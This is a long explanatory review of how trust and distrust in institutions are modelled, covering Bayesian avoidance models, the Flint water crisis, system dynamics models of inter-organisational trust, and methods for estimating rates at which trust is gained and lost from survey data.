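But people don't always avoid those they distrust. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two studies in which people chose whether to hand money to a partner. Participants expected 45 and 59 percent of partners to honor their trust, while 79 and 90 percent actually did. Based on the odds participants would accept in a lottery, only 30 percent should have handed over their money, but 64 and 56 percent did. The researchers think people feel they ought to trust a partner and don't want to insult one by refusing. Few people would worry about insulting a water company, so distrust may lead to avoidance more often with institutions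 than with strangers, but these games can't show that.

### An unbiased learner who gives up

*Trusting* (Meylahn, den Boer and Mandjes, 2023) models how one person learns about an institution. The earlier model of trusters, skeptics and cynics simply assumes that cynics never regain trust, but in this model a person can lose trust permanently because of how they learn.

In the model, a person repeatedly decides whether to rely on an institution, which performs well each time with a fixed probability, its trustworthiness. The person doesn't know this probability, so they start with a prior belief about it and use Bayes' rule to update that belief when they see how the institution performs. But they see this only when they rely on it. If their estimate falls too low, they stop relying on the institution, and the estimate never changes again because they get no new evidence.

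In the simplest case, a good outcome is worth as much as a bad one costs, so the person stays while the estimated chance of a good outcome is at least one-half. With an even prior, that means staying while successes at least equal failures. Suppose the institution performs well 80 percent of the time. Anyone who knew this would stay forever, but 20 percent of people leave after one encounter because it goes badly. The rest are now one success ahead and would have to fall back two steps to leave. If q is the chance of ever falling back one step, the chance of falling back two is q²:

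q = 0.2 + 0.8 × q²

The relevant solution is q = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. One person in four therefore gives up for good on an institution that deserves their reliance, after an average of 1.7 encounters. A person who starts two successes ahead has to fall back three steps before giving up, which has a probability of 0.25³, or 1 in 64.

| How often the institution performs well | Chance of giving up, even prior | Chance of giving up, two successes ahead |
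|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 30% |
| 80% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 11% | 0.1% |

A good reputation strongly protects an institution, even among people who don't interpret events to fit their existing views. A new agency without a record is much more exposed to bad luck in its first few encounters.

In this model, the only mistakes that last are underestimates of an institution's trustworthiness. People who overestimate it keep dealing with it and correct their estimates, while those who underestimate it leave before they can. If people initially consider every level of trustworthiness equally likely, someone who leaves after one bad encounter will always put the chance of good performance at one-third. Those who stay eventually learn that it is 0.80. The average estimate across the population settles at about 0.69, even though nobody gives failures more weight than successes.

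Real people probably give up less quickly than the person in the model, who considers only the next encounter and ignores what they could learn from another try. Someone who expects to need a hospital for the next forty years has good reason to give it a second chance.

Distrust can also persist when people reduce contact with an institution without ending it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) calls this a generalization of the "hot stove effect", in which learners avoid whatever has hurt them. In one example, outcomes are as likely to be good as bad and average zero. A learner sees two outcomes, then ten more if the first two averaged above zero, but only one more if they averaged below it. After a first average of +1, the ten later outcomes bring the expected average down to 1/6. After a first average of −1, the single later outcome raises it only to −2/3.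 When outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59 percent are below zero.

Learners who use Bayes' rule do better because they allow for how little they have seen. Their beliefs are right on average, but in Denrell's comparable example 53 percent still end up too pessimistic. The pessimists' errors are smaller than the optimists' because the pessimists have less evidence and hold less extreme views. A survey that only counted how many people's trust was above a cut-point could show a distrustful majority even when the average belief was accurate. The bias fades as learners gather more evidence, so reduced contact delays recovery, while complete avoidance can prevent it.

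### Counting the same effect twice

A modeler can represent reduced contact by making trust change more slowly when it is low:

dT/dt = a × T × (P − T)

P is the institution's performance as judged by the people who deal with it, and a sets how fast trust changes overall. Gains and losses have equal weights. Suppose a is 0.5 per year, trust has settled at 0.80, and performance drops to 0.20. Trust falls to 0.50, halfway to its new level, in 2.2 years. If performance returns to 0.80 after trust has settled at 0.20, trust takes 4.0 years to climb back to 0.50. The recovery is slower because fewer people are dealing with the institution and can see the improvement.

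A modeler who fitted the equation with two time constants to those halfway points would get a recovery constant 1.8 times as long as the decline constant, and might attribute the difference to negativity bias. If the modeler then made losses count 1.8 times as much as gains in a model that already included avoidance, the climb back to 0.50 would take 7.3 years instead of 4.0, because the model would count the effect of avoidance twice.

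The experimental ratios are safer to use alongside avoidance, because most participants had no way to avoid the news. A modeler could keep the ratio within the experimental range of 1 to 2 and let avoidance account for any further slowness in regaining trust. A model that leaves out avoidance and uses a larger ratio may fit past surveys just as well, but it can't predict what happens if people start dealing with the institution more often, for example because its competitor closes.

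If distrust persists because people avoid the institution, those who have to keep using it should regain trust sooner than those who can leave. That difference should be much smaller if distrust persists because of a bias toward bad news.

### Flint and the idea of two stable states

Under the contact equation, trust eventually reaches the level that performance deserves, unless it starts at exactly zero. *Conceptualizing trust and distrust as alternative stable states* (Hamm, Carrera and colleagues, 2023) makes the stronger claim that trust and distrust each sustain themselves and that a threshold separates them. The idea comes from ecology, where researchers have proposed since the 1960s that a community of species can settle into any one of several stable states (Beisner and colleagues, 2003).

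Suppose people with trust above 0.40 use an agency and see it perform at 0.80, while people below 0.40 stay away and hear rumors that it performs at 0.10. Both groups' trust moves toward what they see or hear. A scandal that cuts trust to 0.45 does no lasting damage, but one that cuts it to 0.35 sends trust down to 0.10, even if the agency performs equally well after both.

Hamm and colleagues applied the theory to Flint, Michigan. In April 2014, the city switched its water source to save money and didn't treat the new water properly, so lead leached from the pipes. *Characteristics of Participants Who Consented to Share Data*, a paper on a public health registry, reports that officials repeatedly dismissed residents' complaints and that the state took 18 months to acknowledge the contamination. More than 100,000 people were exposed to lead and other contaminants.

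The water has improved a great deal since then. When the US Environmental Protection Agency lifted its emergency order in May 2025, it reported that lead had tested below the federal action level since July 2016 and that the city had replaced over 97 percent of its lead service lines (EPA, 2025). Yet 11 years after the crisis began, resident Melissa Mays said in a CNN report by Ellis she might never trust her tap water again.

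Lasting distrust of this kind is consistent with two stable states, but also with slow recovery. Mays also said that her unfiltered water was often yellow and smelled foul, so her distrust comes partly from what she still sees and smells. People can't see or taste lead, however, so a resident who went back to drinking the water would learn almost nothing about its lead content. Residents have to rely on test results, often published by the same authorities that had dismissed the complaints. Disbelief in those results may therefore keep distrust in place in Flint, much as avoidance does elsewhere.

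In a survey of Flint residents between August 2019 and April 2020, *Prevalence of Depression and Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Flint, Michigan* found that 78.0 percent had avoided drinking tap water because of the crisis, though that figure doesn't measure how many were still avoiding it. Avoidance may also have spread to places whose water had not failed. According to *Examining recent trends in the racial disparity gap in tap water consumption*, the share of American adults who didn't drink tap water rose from 13.9 percent in 2013–14 to 19.5 percent in 2017–18. The timing is consistent with a reaction to Flint, but the increase could have had other causes.

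Hamm and colleagues collected and analyzed qualitative data with Flint residents. This is a good way to learn how distrust sustains itself, but it can't locate a threshold or rule out slow recovery. A survey that found many trusting and many distrustful residents, with few in between, couldn't do so either, because the two groups may have been treated differently.

Better evidence would come from following people for years after an institution's conduct had improved:

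- With slow recovery, trust should rise from any low level, however gradually. With two stable states, it should stay low or keep falling among people below the threshold, even though conduct is good.
- Two similar towns, one with a small failure and one with a large one, should converge if recovery is merely slow. With two stable states, they could stay apart indefinitely after their services had become equally good.
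- A year of intensive outreach could raise trust permanently if it carried people over a threshold. With slow recovery, it would only bring forward a rise that was coming anyway.

All three tests need good measurements of conduct and a follow-up much longer than the time constant of recovery. Beisner and colleagues note that even ecologists, who can run experiments on their subject, disagree about what counts as evidence. Data on institutions are scarcer. *Do You Trust the Process?* reports that no known network dataset recorded each person's trust in a government body that served them. Until there is good evidence for the threshold, a modeler should treat it as an assumption and also run the model without it.

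### Contact without trust

Avoidance matters much less when people can't stay away. Most workers have to deal with the tax authority whatever they think of it, and a defendant can't choose a different court. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, similarly argues that bad first impressions of individuals tend to last because they reduce contact, but are more likely to change when people meet often anyway. For a tax authority, a modeler could hold contact constant, which removes T as a multiplier in the contact equation and makes trust rise and fall equally fast.

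Compulsory contact with an institution doesn't always give people much evidence about it, though. Many people go decades without appearing in court, so what they think of judges depends on the news they choose to follow. People can also avoid the voluntary parts of a service. Someone who distrusts the police can't refuse a traffic stop but can decide not to report a burglary.

Institutions can also bring the evidence to people who wouldn't look for it, as the police did with their friendly visits in New Haven. Other people's experience helps too. When Meylahn and colleagues simulated two people in contact with each other, the pair was more likely than one person alone to learn how trustworthy the institution was, even if each saw only whether the other still relied on it.

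Another option is a low-stakes trial. *Humble Machines* (2022) discusses the same problem in reverse, with algorithms that decide which people to trust. A hiring algorithm gets no data on how rejected applicants would have performed, so the paper suggests putting some of them back in the pool. Similarly, a patient who distrusts a hospital could go there for a blood test before agreeing to an operation.

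Independent checks can bring people back to an institution they still distrust. *Trustless strategic communication* (Barnoy, 2026) describes a municipality that built a school near high-voltage power lines. The plans put the distance at 65 meters, but a parent measured 45, and many parents said they wouldn't enroll their children. The municipality asked the government regulator to install a radiation sensor and put its live readings online. An automatic system would alert parents and suspend school operations if radiation got too high, and an expert whom the parents' representatives had accepted could order further measures. Within a few weeks enough parents had enrolled their children, but they still insisted they didn't trust the municipality or the mayor.

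A model that inferred trust from enrollment would show a recovery in trust that the parents denied. The modeler therefore needs a separate variable for contact with the institution, which can rise because of trust, necessity or outside checks. Whether that contact then builds trust depends on whom parents credit for good results. If the sensor readings stay low for years, parents may decide that the municipality has become reliable, or only that it behaves well while it is monitored.

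## System dynamics models of trust in organizations and government

The parents near the power lines began cooperating with the municipality before they trusted it, and whether they ever trust it may depend on how the cooperation goes. System dynamics, which simulates stocks, flows and feedback loops on a computer, suits this kind of problem because cooperation and trust can affect each other. Researchers have used it to model government agencies, business partners and online shops. Most of their models contain a version of the same reinforcing loop.

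### Trust, information sharing and results

Suppose a city's housing and health agencies help the same families. If the agencies trust each other, they share case files. Fuller files let them help more families, which gives each agency a reason to trust the other more.

A survey of public employees in several Latin American countries gives some support to the first half of this loop. *Employee Trust and Performance Constraints in Public Sector Organizations* reports that trusting employees do more helpful things that a contract can't require, which eases several constraints on performance. It gives information sharing as one reason. But good results could also have made the employees more trusting, and a single survey can't easily show which caused which.

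To trace the loop with numbers, put trust, sharing and results on scales from 0 to 1 and assume three rules:

sharing = (trust − 0.3) / 0.4, but never below 0 or above 1

results = 0.2 + 0.6 × sharing

trust next year = halfway between trust now and this year's results

The table follows two pairs of agencies that differ only in their starting trust.

| Year | Trust, first pair | Sharing | Results | Trust, second pair | Sharing | Results |
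|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The threshold is 0.50, where results exactly match trust. Above it, results are better than the agencies expect, so trust rises toward 0.80. Below it, trust falls toward 0.20. After one year, trust has barely changed in either pair, and an observer might reasonably conclude that it was stable.

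A reinforcing loop doesn't always have a threshold. Here, an extra 0.10 of trust adds 0.25 to sharing, which adds 0.15 to results. Because 0.15 is more than the original 0.10, small differences grow. If results were instead 0.35 + 0.3 × sharing, an extra 0.10 of trust would add only 0.075 to results, so differences would shrink and both pairs would settle at 0.50. Whether the starting level matters therefore depends on how strong the links are, which an arrow diagram doesn't show.

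Gains and losses are equally fast in this example, so the second pair doesn't collapse because trust is lost faster than it is gained. Making gains slower than losses wouldn't move the threshold, because trust would still rise whenever results were above the current level of trust. But it would change the effect of luck. Suppose trust still closes half the gap when it falls, but only a quarter when it rises. If the first pair has one unlucky year, with results 0.20 worse than the rules give, its trust drops to 0.46 and keeps falling. If the second pair has an equally lucky year, its trust reaches only 0.49 and then collapses. With equal speeds, it would have reached 0.54 and kept rising.

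The city could also order the second pair to share everything for a year. If files shared under orders were as useful as files shared willingly, results would rise to 0.80 and trust to 0.63, well past the threshold.

### A database for New York's homeless shelters

Officials at New York State's Bureau of Housing Services wanted a shared database about homeless people and the services they received. They had the authority to order shelters to supply the data but decided not to use it. Most of the shelters were run by nonprofit organizations, which had good reason to be wary because the bureau inspected and certified them and could use the data to control programs or close them down. The nonprofits also competed with each other for funding and clients. The bureau relied on persuasion, with help from the Center for Technology in Government, a state-funded group that advises public agencies.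 After more than two years, the participants had a working prototype.

Luna-Reyes, in *Trust and Collaboration in Interagency Information Technology Projects*, turned this case into the most detailed of these models. Trust itself is not a stock in it. The stocks hold things that trust depends on, including the providers' knowledge, their good and bad experiences, and the number of providers who have joined. The model then calculates trust from two components:

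- Calculative trust depends on how beneficial and how risky the project looks.
- Knowledge-based trust depends on how the bureau has behaved in the past.

Providers who know little about the bureau rely mostly on calculation, and its record counts for more as they get to know it.

Each component has a reinforcing loop and a counteracting one. Working together can show providers that the project is useful, which raises calculative trust and leads to more joint work, but it can also reveal new risks. Similarly, working together can give providers good or bad experiences with the bureau.

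Good and bad experiences carry equal weight, but their effects differ. Providers start with 5 good experiences and 20 bad ones, mostly because an earlier project went badly, so 20 percent of their experiences are good. One more good experience raises that share by 3.1 points, and one more bad one lowers it by 0.8. For a provider with 20 good experiences and 5 bad ones, one more good experience raises the share by 0.8 points, and one more bad one lowers it by 3.1. As in Pant and Yu's equations, whether bad events have more impact depends on the level of trust.

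Another loop, a form of confirmatory bias, works against this, because providers tend to overlook experiences that don't fit most of their earlier ones. Luna-Reyes considers this bias central to path dependence. To see why, suppose an extreme case in which every encounter is ambiguous, and the chance that a provider judges it to be good equals the share of good experiences so far. A provider who starts with one good and one bad experience could end up with any share of good experiences between 0 and 100 percent, all equally likely, however consistently the bureau behaves. A provider who starts with 5 good and 20 bad will probably stay near 20 percent. Early encounters matter far more than later ones because there is less history to outweigh them.

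The shelter model extends a model of interpersonal trust that Luna-Reyes, Cresswell and Richardson published in 2004. In the earlier model, two parties interact at a constant rate, and the risks and benefits of working together never change. In the shelter model, providers can join or leave, and they discover the risks and benefits as they go.

The main simulation covers 15 months and 132 providers. At first the providers rate the project's value to them at 0.1, when its true value is 0.9, and rate the risk of confidential information leaking at the maximum. As the bureau reassures them and they learn more, trust rises. Only about 20 join, because many of the others feel that those members represent them.

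Five further simulations change the assumptions. If providers know nothing about the bureau beforehand, trust stays low for longer and then rises quickly. Trust falls in only two of the six simulations, both of which start with providers who greatly overestimate the benefits. In one of these two, providers also underestimate the risk, yet their trust ends up higher than in the other because seeing little risk leads them to join early and get to know a bureau that treats them well.

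Luna-Reyes concludes that reducing perceived risk may be a better way to start a collaboration than promoting its benefits. This makes sense when people overestimate the risk, but final trust is highest in a simulation where they underestimate it. In that simulation, the true risk that the state will use the data in funding decisions is 0.8, compared with 0.5 in the main simulation. A modeler who looked only at how much the shelters trust the bureau would mistake this for the best outcome, even though the database is more dangerous to the shelters.

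In another simulation, the bureau doesn't care about the providers' needs at all, but their trust rises for 13 months before it starts to fall. Slightly lower trust makes recruiting harder, so the team works harder to contact providers, which also calms their fears about confidentiality. A project that ended after a year would end while trust in the bureau was still rising, even though the bureau didn't deserve it.

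The model's structure is based on direct observation, interviews and project documents, more evidence than most of these models have. But nobody measured the providers' trust over time, and the scales for risk and benefit are arbitrary. The simulation reproduces only the case's general pattern of slow engagement followed by cooperation. Luna-Reyes acknowledges that other processes might explain how trust develops in short projects.

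### Partners who can pull each other up or down

Kapmeier and Struben (2017), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Alliance Capabilities*, simulate two firms that form an alliance to learn together. Each firm has a stock of trust and a stock of contributions, such as staff time. Trust leads a firm to contribute more, which makes joint work more productive, and productive work builds trust.

In the first experiment, both firms' contributions drop by 10 percent for five weeks. Trust and contributions then keep shrinking, and the alliance never reaches its goals. If contributions temporarily rise by 10 percent instead, trust and contributions keep growing, and the firms reach their goals in week 34. These small changes decide the outcome because the simulation starts exactly on the boundary between success and failure. Firms that started well above the boundary would survive the same drop, so the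 experiment does not show that trust between firms is extremely fragile.

The model uses the same rate for gains and losses of trust. The change in trust is also proportional to its current level, so a firm's trust changes slowly in either direction when it is low. These equations can produce a collapse, but they cannot make trust slow to build and easy to destroy, as the paper describes it.

A low-trust partner does more damage when the firms need each other's specialized knowledge, because an enthusiastic partner can make up for a reluctant one only if their contributions are interchangeable. Two interdependent firms with starting trust of 0.40 and 0.20 reach their goals in week 30. With 0.45 and 0.15, which is the same total, they take at least nine weeks longer.

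The printed equation implies the reverse. It raises each firm's contribution to the power 1/ρ, adds the two together and raises the sum to the power ρ, where ρ is 1 for interchangeable contributions and approaches 0 for interdependent ones. If ρ is 0.1 and the contributions are 1 and 0.2, the result is 1.0, the same as if the weaker partner had contributed nothing. Interdependent firms could then rely entirely on the more willing one. The simulations presumably used a different formula, and anyone reusing the model should check this first.

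The most useful result is about openness, or how much of its knowledge a firm shares. Sharing more helps the alliance but may strengthen a competitor. If the other firm's contributions are fixed, the best level is just under 0.4. If they depend on trust, the alliance stays trapped at a low level unless openness is above 0.52, and the best level is about 0.6 when all the feedback loops are active. A manager who ignored trust would choose a level that looked optimal but caused the alliance to fail. The exact numbers depend on invented costs and curves, but real organizations could easily make the same mistake, including two government agencies that each share only as much as seems worthwhile this year.

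In *Trust and Distrust in Long-Term Business Relationships*, Schwarz and Ewaldt ask how trust and distrust turn into each other between two business partners who can't end their relationship. Each partner has two stocks, short-term sentiment and long-term experience, which both range from 0 to 2. Trust is a weighted average of the two, and values below 1 count as distrust. Rewards that exceed expectations raise sentiment, which slowly raises experience. Trust also encourages abuse, because a long run of good experiences makes a partner more tempted to cheat.

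Gains and losses differ in three ways:

- One violation cancels out several good actions.
- A trusting person responds more to good events, and a distrustful person to bad ones.
- Sentiment and experience erode by themselves when they are above 1, but not when they are below it.

The last rule appears in the equations with little discussion, but it is a strong form of speed asymmetry because trust fades without constant upkeep, while distrust lasts until something good happens.

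Schwarz and Ewaldt ran six scenarios, each covering 208 weeks. When both partners start with trust, or both with distrust, that attitude strengthens. A trusting partner can win over a mildly distrustful one in about 70 weeks, but not a strongly distrustful one. With a strongly distrustful partner, the trusting partner loses trust and never gets back to the starting level.

The result changes if the trusting partner gives the distrustful one unusually generous rewards during the second and third years. The distrustful partner starts to trust after week 78, and both still trust each other a year after the extra rewards stop, though less than before. A 2018 model of mutual trust in governance networks similarly suggests that acting reliably toward an unreliable partner can raise trust. This is a reason not to always repay bad conduct in kind, but generosity is safer in a simulation, where the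 modeler knows the partner can be won over.

The scenarios also hardly test how violations affect trust, although the model gives violations extra weight. In five of the six, neither partner can perceive the other's cheating. In the sixth, one partner can, and trust settles slightly lower.

### Customers and the wider public

The stock-and-flow account of online shopping by Joyce and Winch is the closest of these models to the simple picture of trust as water in a tank. Trust is a single stock with three flows, and each can either fill or drain it:

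- Experience: how many purchases a customer has made, and how well they went.
- Extrapolation: what customers expect from their general understanding of the technology.
- Hypothesized problems: what customers fear might go wrong, based on how risky the company and the transaction seem.

Trust makes a purchase more likely, and the experience gained from a purchase feeds back into trust, forming a reinforcing loop. Managers can add a balancing loop by responding to poor sales with better information, free trials or clearer return policies.

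Perceived risk also moves toward actual risk after a delay. Joyce and Winch mostly have in mind a company that is safer than customers believe, so closing this gap builds trust. If a company is riskier than customers believe, closing the gap reduces trust, and honest information speeds up the loss. A public agency that plans to publish its error rates should first find out whether it is safer or riskier than the public believes.

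Joyce and Winch drew diagrams but used no equations or data. A two-headed arrow shows that trust can be gained or lost, but not whether it is lost faster than it is gained. Their account is more useful as a checklist of causes than as a basis for predictions.

Powell and Onggo (2014), in *The Dynamics of Public Trust in a Business Organisation*, also produced a diagram, based on a two-hour discussion with eight business consultants. The consultants thought that people examine a company's character only if they doubt its competence, and that only doubts about character damage trust directly. They also thought that direct experience outweighs media reports, and that people would sooner stop reading a newspaper than accept a story that contradicted their own experience.

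If this is right, a failure of competence has a delayed and uncertain effect, because it leads to an investigation and the loss of trust depends on what people find. That would fit the nuclear plant experiment, in which admitted mistakes did far less damage than concealed ones. But the claim rests on what eight consultants believe about the public, without responses from the public itself.

### Trust in conduct and confidence in outcomes

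A similar distinction is central to the work on government by Martinez-Moyano, Samsa and colleagues, who began publishing on the subject in 2007. Martinez-Moyano and Samsa (2008), in *A Feedback Theory of Trust and Confidence in Government*, link trust to how officials behave and confidence to performance, or how things turn out. Their definition of trust is narrower than the usual one, willingness to rely on a government, which could rest on either behavior or performance.

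Conduct and outcomes often diverge. Suppose an emergency agency prepares carefully and tells the truth, but an exceptional flood overwhelms it, and the public rates its conduct at 0.8 and its outcomes at 0.3. Another agency neglects its work and hides the fact, but no flood comes, and the public rates its conduct at 0.3 and its outcomes at 0.8. A single stock that averages the two ratings would move toward 0.55 for both agencies. If luck then evens out and both outcome ratings move to 0.55, the averages become 0.68 for the careful agency and 0.43 for the negligent one. A model with separate stocks for conduct and outcomes would have distinguished the agencies from the start.

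Martinez-Moyano and Samsa's theory also includes how people form perceptions, which depends on attention, memory and expectations. A modeler could make any of these asymmetric, for example by having people remember failures longer than successes. Expectations can also form a counteracting loop, because improvement may raise the standard for the next improvement, as with the baseline in Pant and Yu's model.

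In an article about the police, PA Times summarizes research by Martinez-Moyano and colleagues in which both officials and the public perceive actual outcomes through the outcomes they remember and expect. Each group then acts on its perceptions. For example, officers who expect hostility might become more guarded, and residents could take this as confirmation that the police don't respect them. *An Action-Perception Theory of Trust and Confidence in Government* (2012) develops this idea into a loop in which judgments lead to decisions that reshape the perceptions and expectations of everyone involved.

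*Trust and its determinants*, an OECD paper, finds that perceived integrity is the strongest determinant of trust in government, and that perceptions of how institutions perform are also strongly correlated with that trust. This is some evidence for including both conduct and outcomes in a model, but it doesn't show that they need different rates of gain and loss. The experts disagree on that point. The consultants thought doubts about character do the direct damage, whereas Earle, Cvetkovich and Siegrist consider confidence the fragile one. A modeler could start by giving both stocks the same ratio of loss to gain, then vary each separately.

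Gallup asks Americans about "confidence" and the election study asks how often they "trust" the government, but neither question separates conduct from outcomes. A modeler therefore can't tell from the choice of word which stock the answers measure.

### The models compared

| Model | What fills and drains trust | Main loops | Gains and losses | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna-Reyes | Perceived benefits and risks; good and bad experiences | Work builds trust and brings more work; work also reveals risks and bad conduct | Relative impact depends on past experiences | Case study of one project, matched only in its general pattern |
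| Kapmeier and Struben | Productive or unproductive joint work | Trust, contributions and openness reinforce each other | Same rate | Earlier research; no data |
| Schwarz and Ewaldt | Rewards compared with expectations; erosion | Rewards build trust; trust encourages cheating | Violations weigh more; trust erodes but distrust doesn't | Earlier research; no data |
| Joyce and Winch | Experience, technical understanding, feared problems | Trust leads to purchases and experience; managers respond to poor sales | Not specified | Earlier research; diagrams only |
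| Powell and Onggo | Direct experience and second-hand reports | Doubts about competence lead to scrutiny of character | Doubts about character do direct damage | Discussion with eight consultants |
| Martinez-Moyano and Samsa | Conduct for trust, outcomes for confidence | Decisions reshape perceptions and expectations | Attention, memory and expectations filter both | Findings from cognitive psychology |

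### The value of a model built mainly from theory

Kapmeier and Struben reasonably argue that a simulation checks whether a theory's assumptions can produce the behavior it is supposed to explain. A written theory can claim that trust is fragile without specifying how, but a modeler has to specify it in an equation. Schwarz and Ewaldt, for example, had to decide whether distrust fades with time, and because they wrote down their answer, other people can disagree with it.

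Simulation also helps because people struggle to predict even a single stock, as Sterman's bathtub experiment showed. Managers are unlikely to foresee the threshold for openness from a diagram with three loops, so a simulated model is more useful than a diagram alone, even when both rest on the same literature.

The main objection is that many different structures can produce the same curve. In the sharing example, the first pair's trust climbs from 0.55 to 0.65 in five years because trust, sharing and results reinforce each other. Trust would follow exactly the same path without this loop if a growing budget improved results from 0.58 to 0.68 over the same period and trust responded to results as before. Even with perfect records of both trust and results, nobody could tell which explanation was right. The shelter model has a similar problem within a single set of equations, since trust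 rises for a year whether or not the bureau cares about the providers.

This matters most when someone uses the model to choose a policy. Suppose a court stops the two agencies from sharing files after five years. If the loop was responsible, results drop to 0.20 and trust falls to 0.43 within a year. If the budget was responsible, results stay the same and trust continues to rise slightly.

The thresholds call for particular caution because they appear when the links in a loop are strong enough, and the modelers chose that strength without measuring it. The simulations therefore show that a small early difference in trust could decide whether a collaboration succeeds, but not how often this happens. Someone modeling trust in a government should run the model with both strong and weak links. If the forecast changes from recovery to collapse, the strength of the links is the first thing to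 measure.

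## Estimating the rates and testing the model

To measure how strong these links are, or how fast trust rises and falls, a modeler needs two records: one of trust, and one of how well the institution performed over the same years. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a series that measures the institution's performance.
2. Fit a model in which trust rises and falls at the same rate.
3. Fit it again with separate rates for rising and falling.
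4. Check which version better predicts years left out of the fitting.
5. Report the range of rates that the data allow, as well as the best estimate.

It is tempting to skip the first step, because a graph of trust seems to show both rates already.

### Why a fast fall and a slow rise prove little

Suppose trust and performance both start at 0.60, and trust moves toward performance with a time constant of 4 years in both directions. Performance suddenly drops to 0.30, then improves by 0.03 a year for ten years. Trust falls to 0.45 in about five years and takes almost 14 more years to return to 0.59. It loses 0.063 in its worst year and gains only about 0.020 in its best. The public responds equally fast to good and bad performance in this example, but because performance drops suddenly and recovers gradually, a graph of trust looks like a clear case of speed asymmetry.

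Institutional performance often falls quickly and recovers slowly. Unemployment tends to jump in a recession and come down over several years, and a water system can fail in a week and take a decade to rebuild. Bad shocks can also be more frequent than good ones. In either case, trust can fall faster than it rises even if people respond as strongly to good performance as to bad.

Adding up all the gains and losses doesn't solve the problem. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes a simulation in which bad events had 1.5 times the impact of good ones. Yet the ratio of total trust lost to total trust gained averaged only 0.31, ranging from 0.53 when the robot was 30 percent reliable to 0.13 when it was 90 percent reliable. The paper attributes the low ratios to the scarcity of failures, which is hard to accept at 30 percent reliability, where failures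 presumably outnumbered successes.

A simpler explanation is that this ratio only shows whether trust rose or fell overall. If trust starts and ends at 0.50, it has lost exactly as much as it gained, so the ratio is 1 whatever the weights. A ratio of 0.31 means trust rose, but it can't be used to test whether failures weigh more.

### Choosing a measure of performance

The performance series should come from a source other than the trust survey. People who distrust a government tend to say it performs badly, so their two answers will move together even if performance has no effect on trust. Party loyalty makes this worse. In an interview by Sides (2015), the political scientists Marc Hetherington and Thomas Rudolph note that in 2012 most Democrats thought the economy was improving, while most Republicans thought it was getting worse. Official figures on income, crime or waiting times avoid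 this problem, although the public may not notice what they measure.

The modeler also has to choose whether to measure performance by its level or its recent change. *Attention, Asymmetry, and Government Popularity in Britain* gives the example of 1984, when the American public credited President Reagan with an economic recovery. Unemployment was higher than when he took office but had been falling steadily since the recession of 1982–83. The public's reaction makes sense if the modeler enters the change in unemployment, but it seems to reward failure if the modeler enters the level.

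Estimation is also difficult because performance and trust are rarely measured on the same scale. A 7.9-point fall in trust over a year could equally reflect a drop in performance equivalent to 20 points of trust, with a time constant of 2 years, or one equivalent to 40 points, with a time constant of 4.6 years. When data can't separate two sets of parameter values, statisticians say that the parameters are not identifiable. A longer record would settle this case if performance stayed low long enough, because trust would eventually fall by either 20 or 40 points.

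### Fitting the rates

The usual tool is an error-correction regression. The "error" is the gap between trust and the level that performance would support. In its symmetric form, it is a yearly version of the gap-closing equation:

change in trust = k × (level that performance supports − trust last year) + noise

Here k is the share of the gap that trust closes in a year. The modeler can estimate it, and then test for speed asymmetry, as follows:

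1. Use the whole record to estimate how trust relates to performance in the long run. This gives the level of trust that each year's performance supports.
2. Subtract last year's trust from that level to get each year's gap.
3. Find the value of k that best predicts the yearly changes in trust from the gaps. This is the symmetric model.
4. Sort the gaps into two columns. If performance supports 0.50 and trust was 0.42, enter 0.08 in the "rising" column and 0 in the "falling" column. If trust was 0.58, enter 0 and −0.08.
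5. Fit the regression again with a separate k for each column.
6. Convert each k into a time constant, which is −1/ln(1 − k). A k of 0.39 gives about 2 years, and a k of 0.15 gives about 6.
7. Calculate a 95 percent interval for the difference between the two values of k. If it includes zero, the data don't establish a speed asymmetry.

The natural starting point is a symmetric model, in which trust is gained and lost at the same rate. *The Negativity Bias and The Effect of Policy Change* notes that most models of how individuals form political opinions assume that good and bad considerations have similar influence. A model with separate rates will always fit the data used to estimate them at least as well, because it can reproduce the symmetric model by setting the two rates equal, so a slightly better fit is no evidence of asymmetry.

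This regression tests for speed asymmetry. To test for impact asymmetry, the modeler can split the yearly changes in performance into improvements and deteriorations and give each its own coefficient. Allison describes a version for surveys that follow the same people, and justifies it with a model of how the data could arise. Including both kinds of asymmetry in one regression means estimating four coefficients, often from only 30 or 40 yearly observations.

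### What polls of 1,000 people can show

Suppose 30 percent of the public trusts an institution, and two polls a year apart each question 1,000 people. Even if nobody changes their mind, the two results will usually differ a little. The 95 percent margin for the change is:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) = 0.040, or about 4 points

If performance drops by 20 points and trust follows with a time constant of 2 years, trust falls by 7.9 points in the first year, well outside the margin of error. If performance instead improves by 20 points and the time constant for recovery is 6 years, trust rises by only 3.1 points in the first year, which two polls can't reliably distinguish from no change.

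| | Fall, time constant of 2 years | Recovery, time constant of 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| True change in the first year | −7.9 points | +3.1 points |
| Chance that two polls show a statistically significant change | 97% | 32% |
| Time constants that fit, if the polls happen to show the true change | 1.1 to 4.7 years | 2.3 years to no recovery at all |

An analyst who counts only statistically significant changes will probably report the fall and miss the recovery. But the polls don't prove that the rates differ, because a time constant of 3 years in both directions would fit both results. An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require about three falls and three recoveries of this size, even if sampling error were the only source of noise.

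A recovery is easier to measure after a longer wait. One with a time constant of 6 years reaches 7.9 points after three years, but another shock may arrive before then. Either averaging four polls a year or questioning 4,000 people instead of 1,000 halves the margin of error to 2 points.

Interviewing the same people twice also reduces the margin of error. Suppose 10 percent of them gain trust between the interviews and 7 percent lose it, a net rise of 3 points. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 2.5 points instead of 4, because the people who didn't change their minds no longer add noise.

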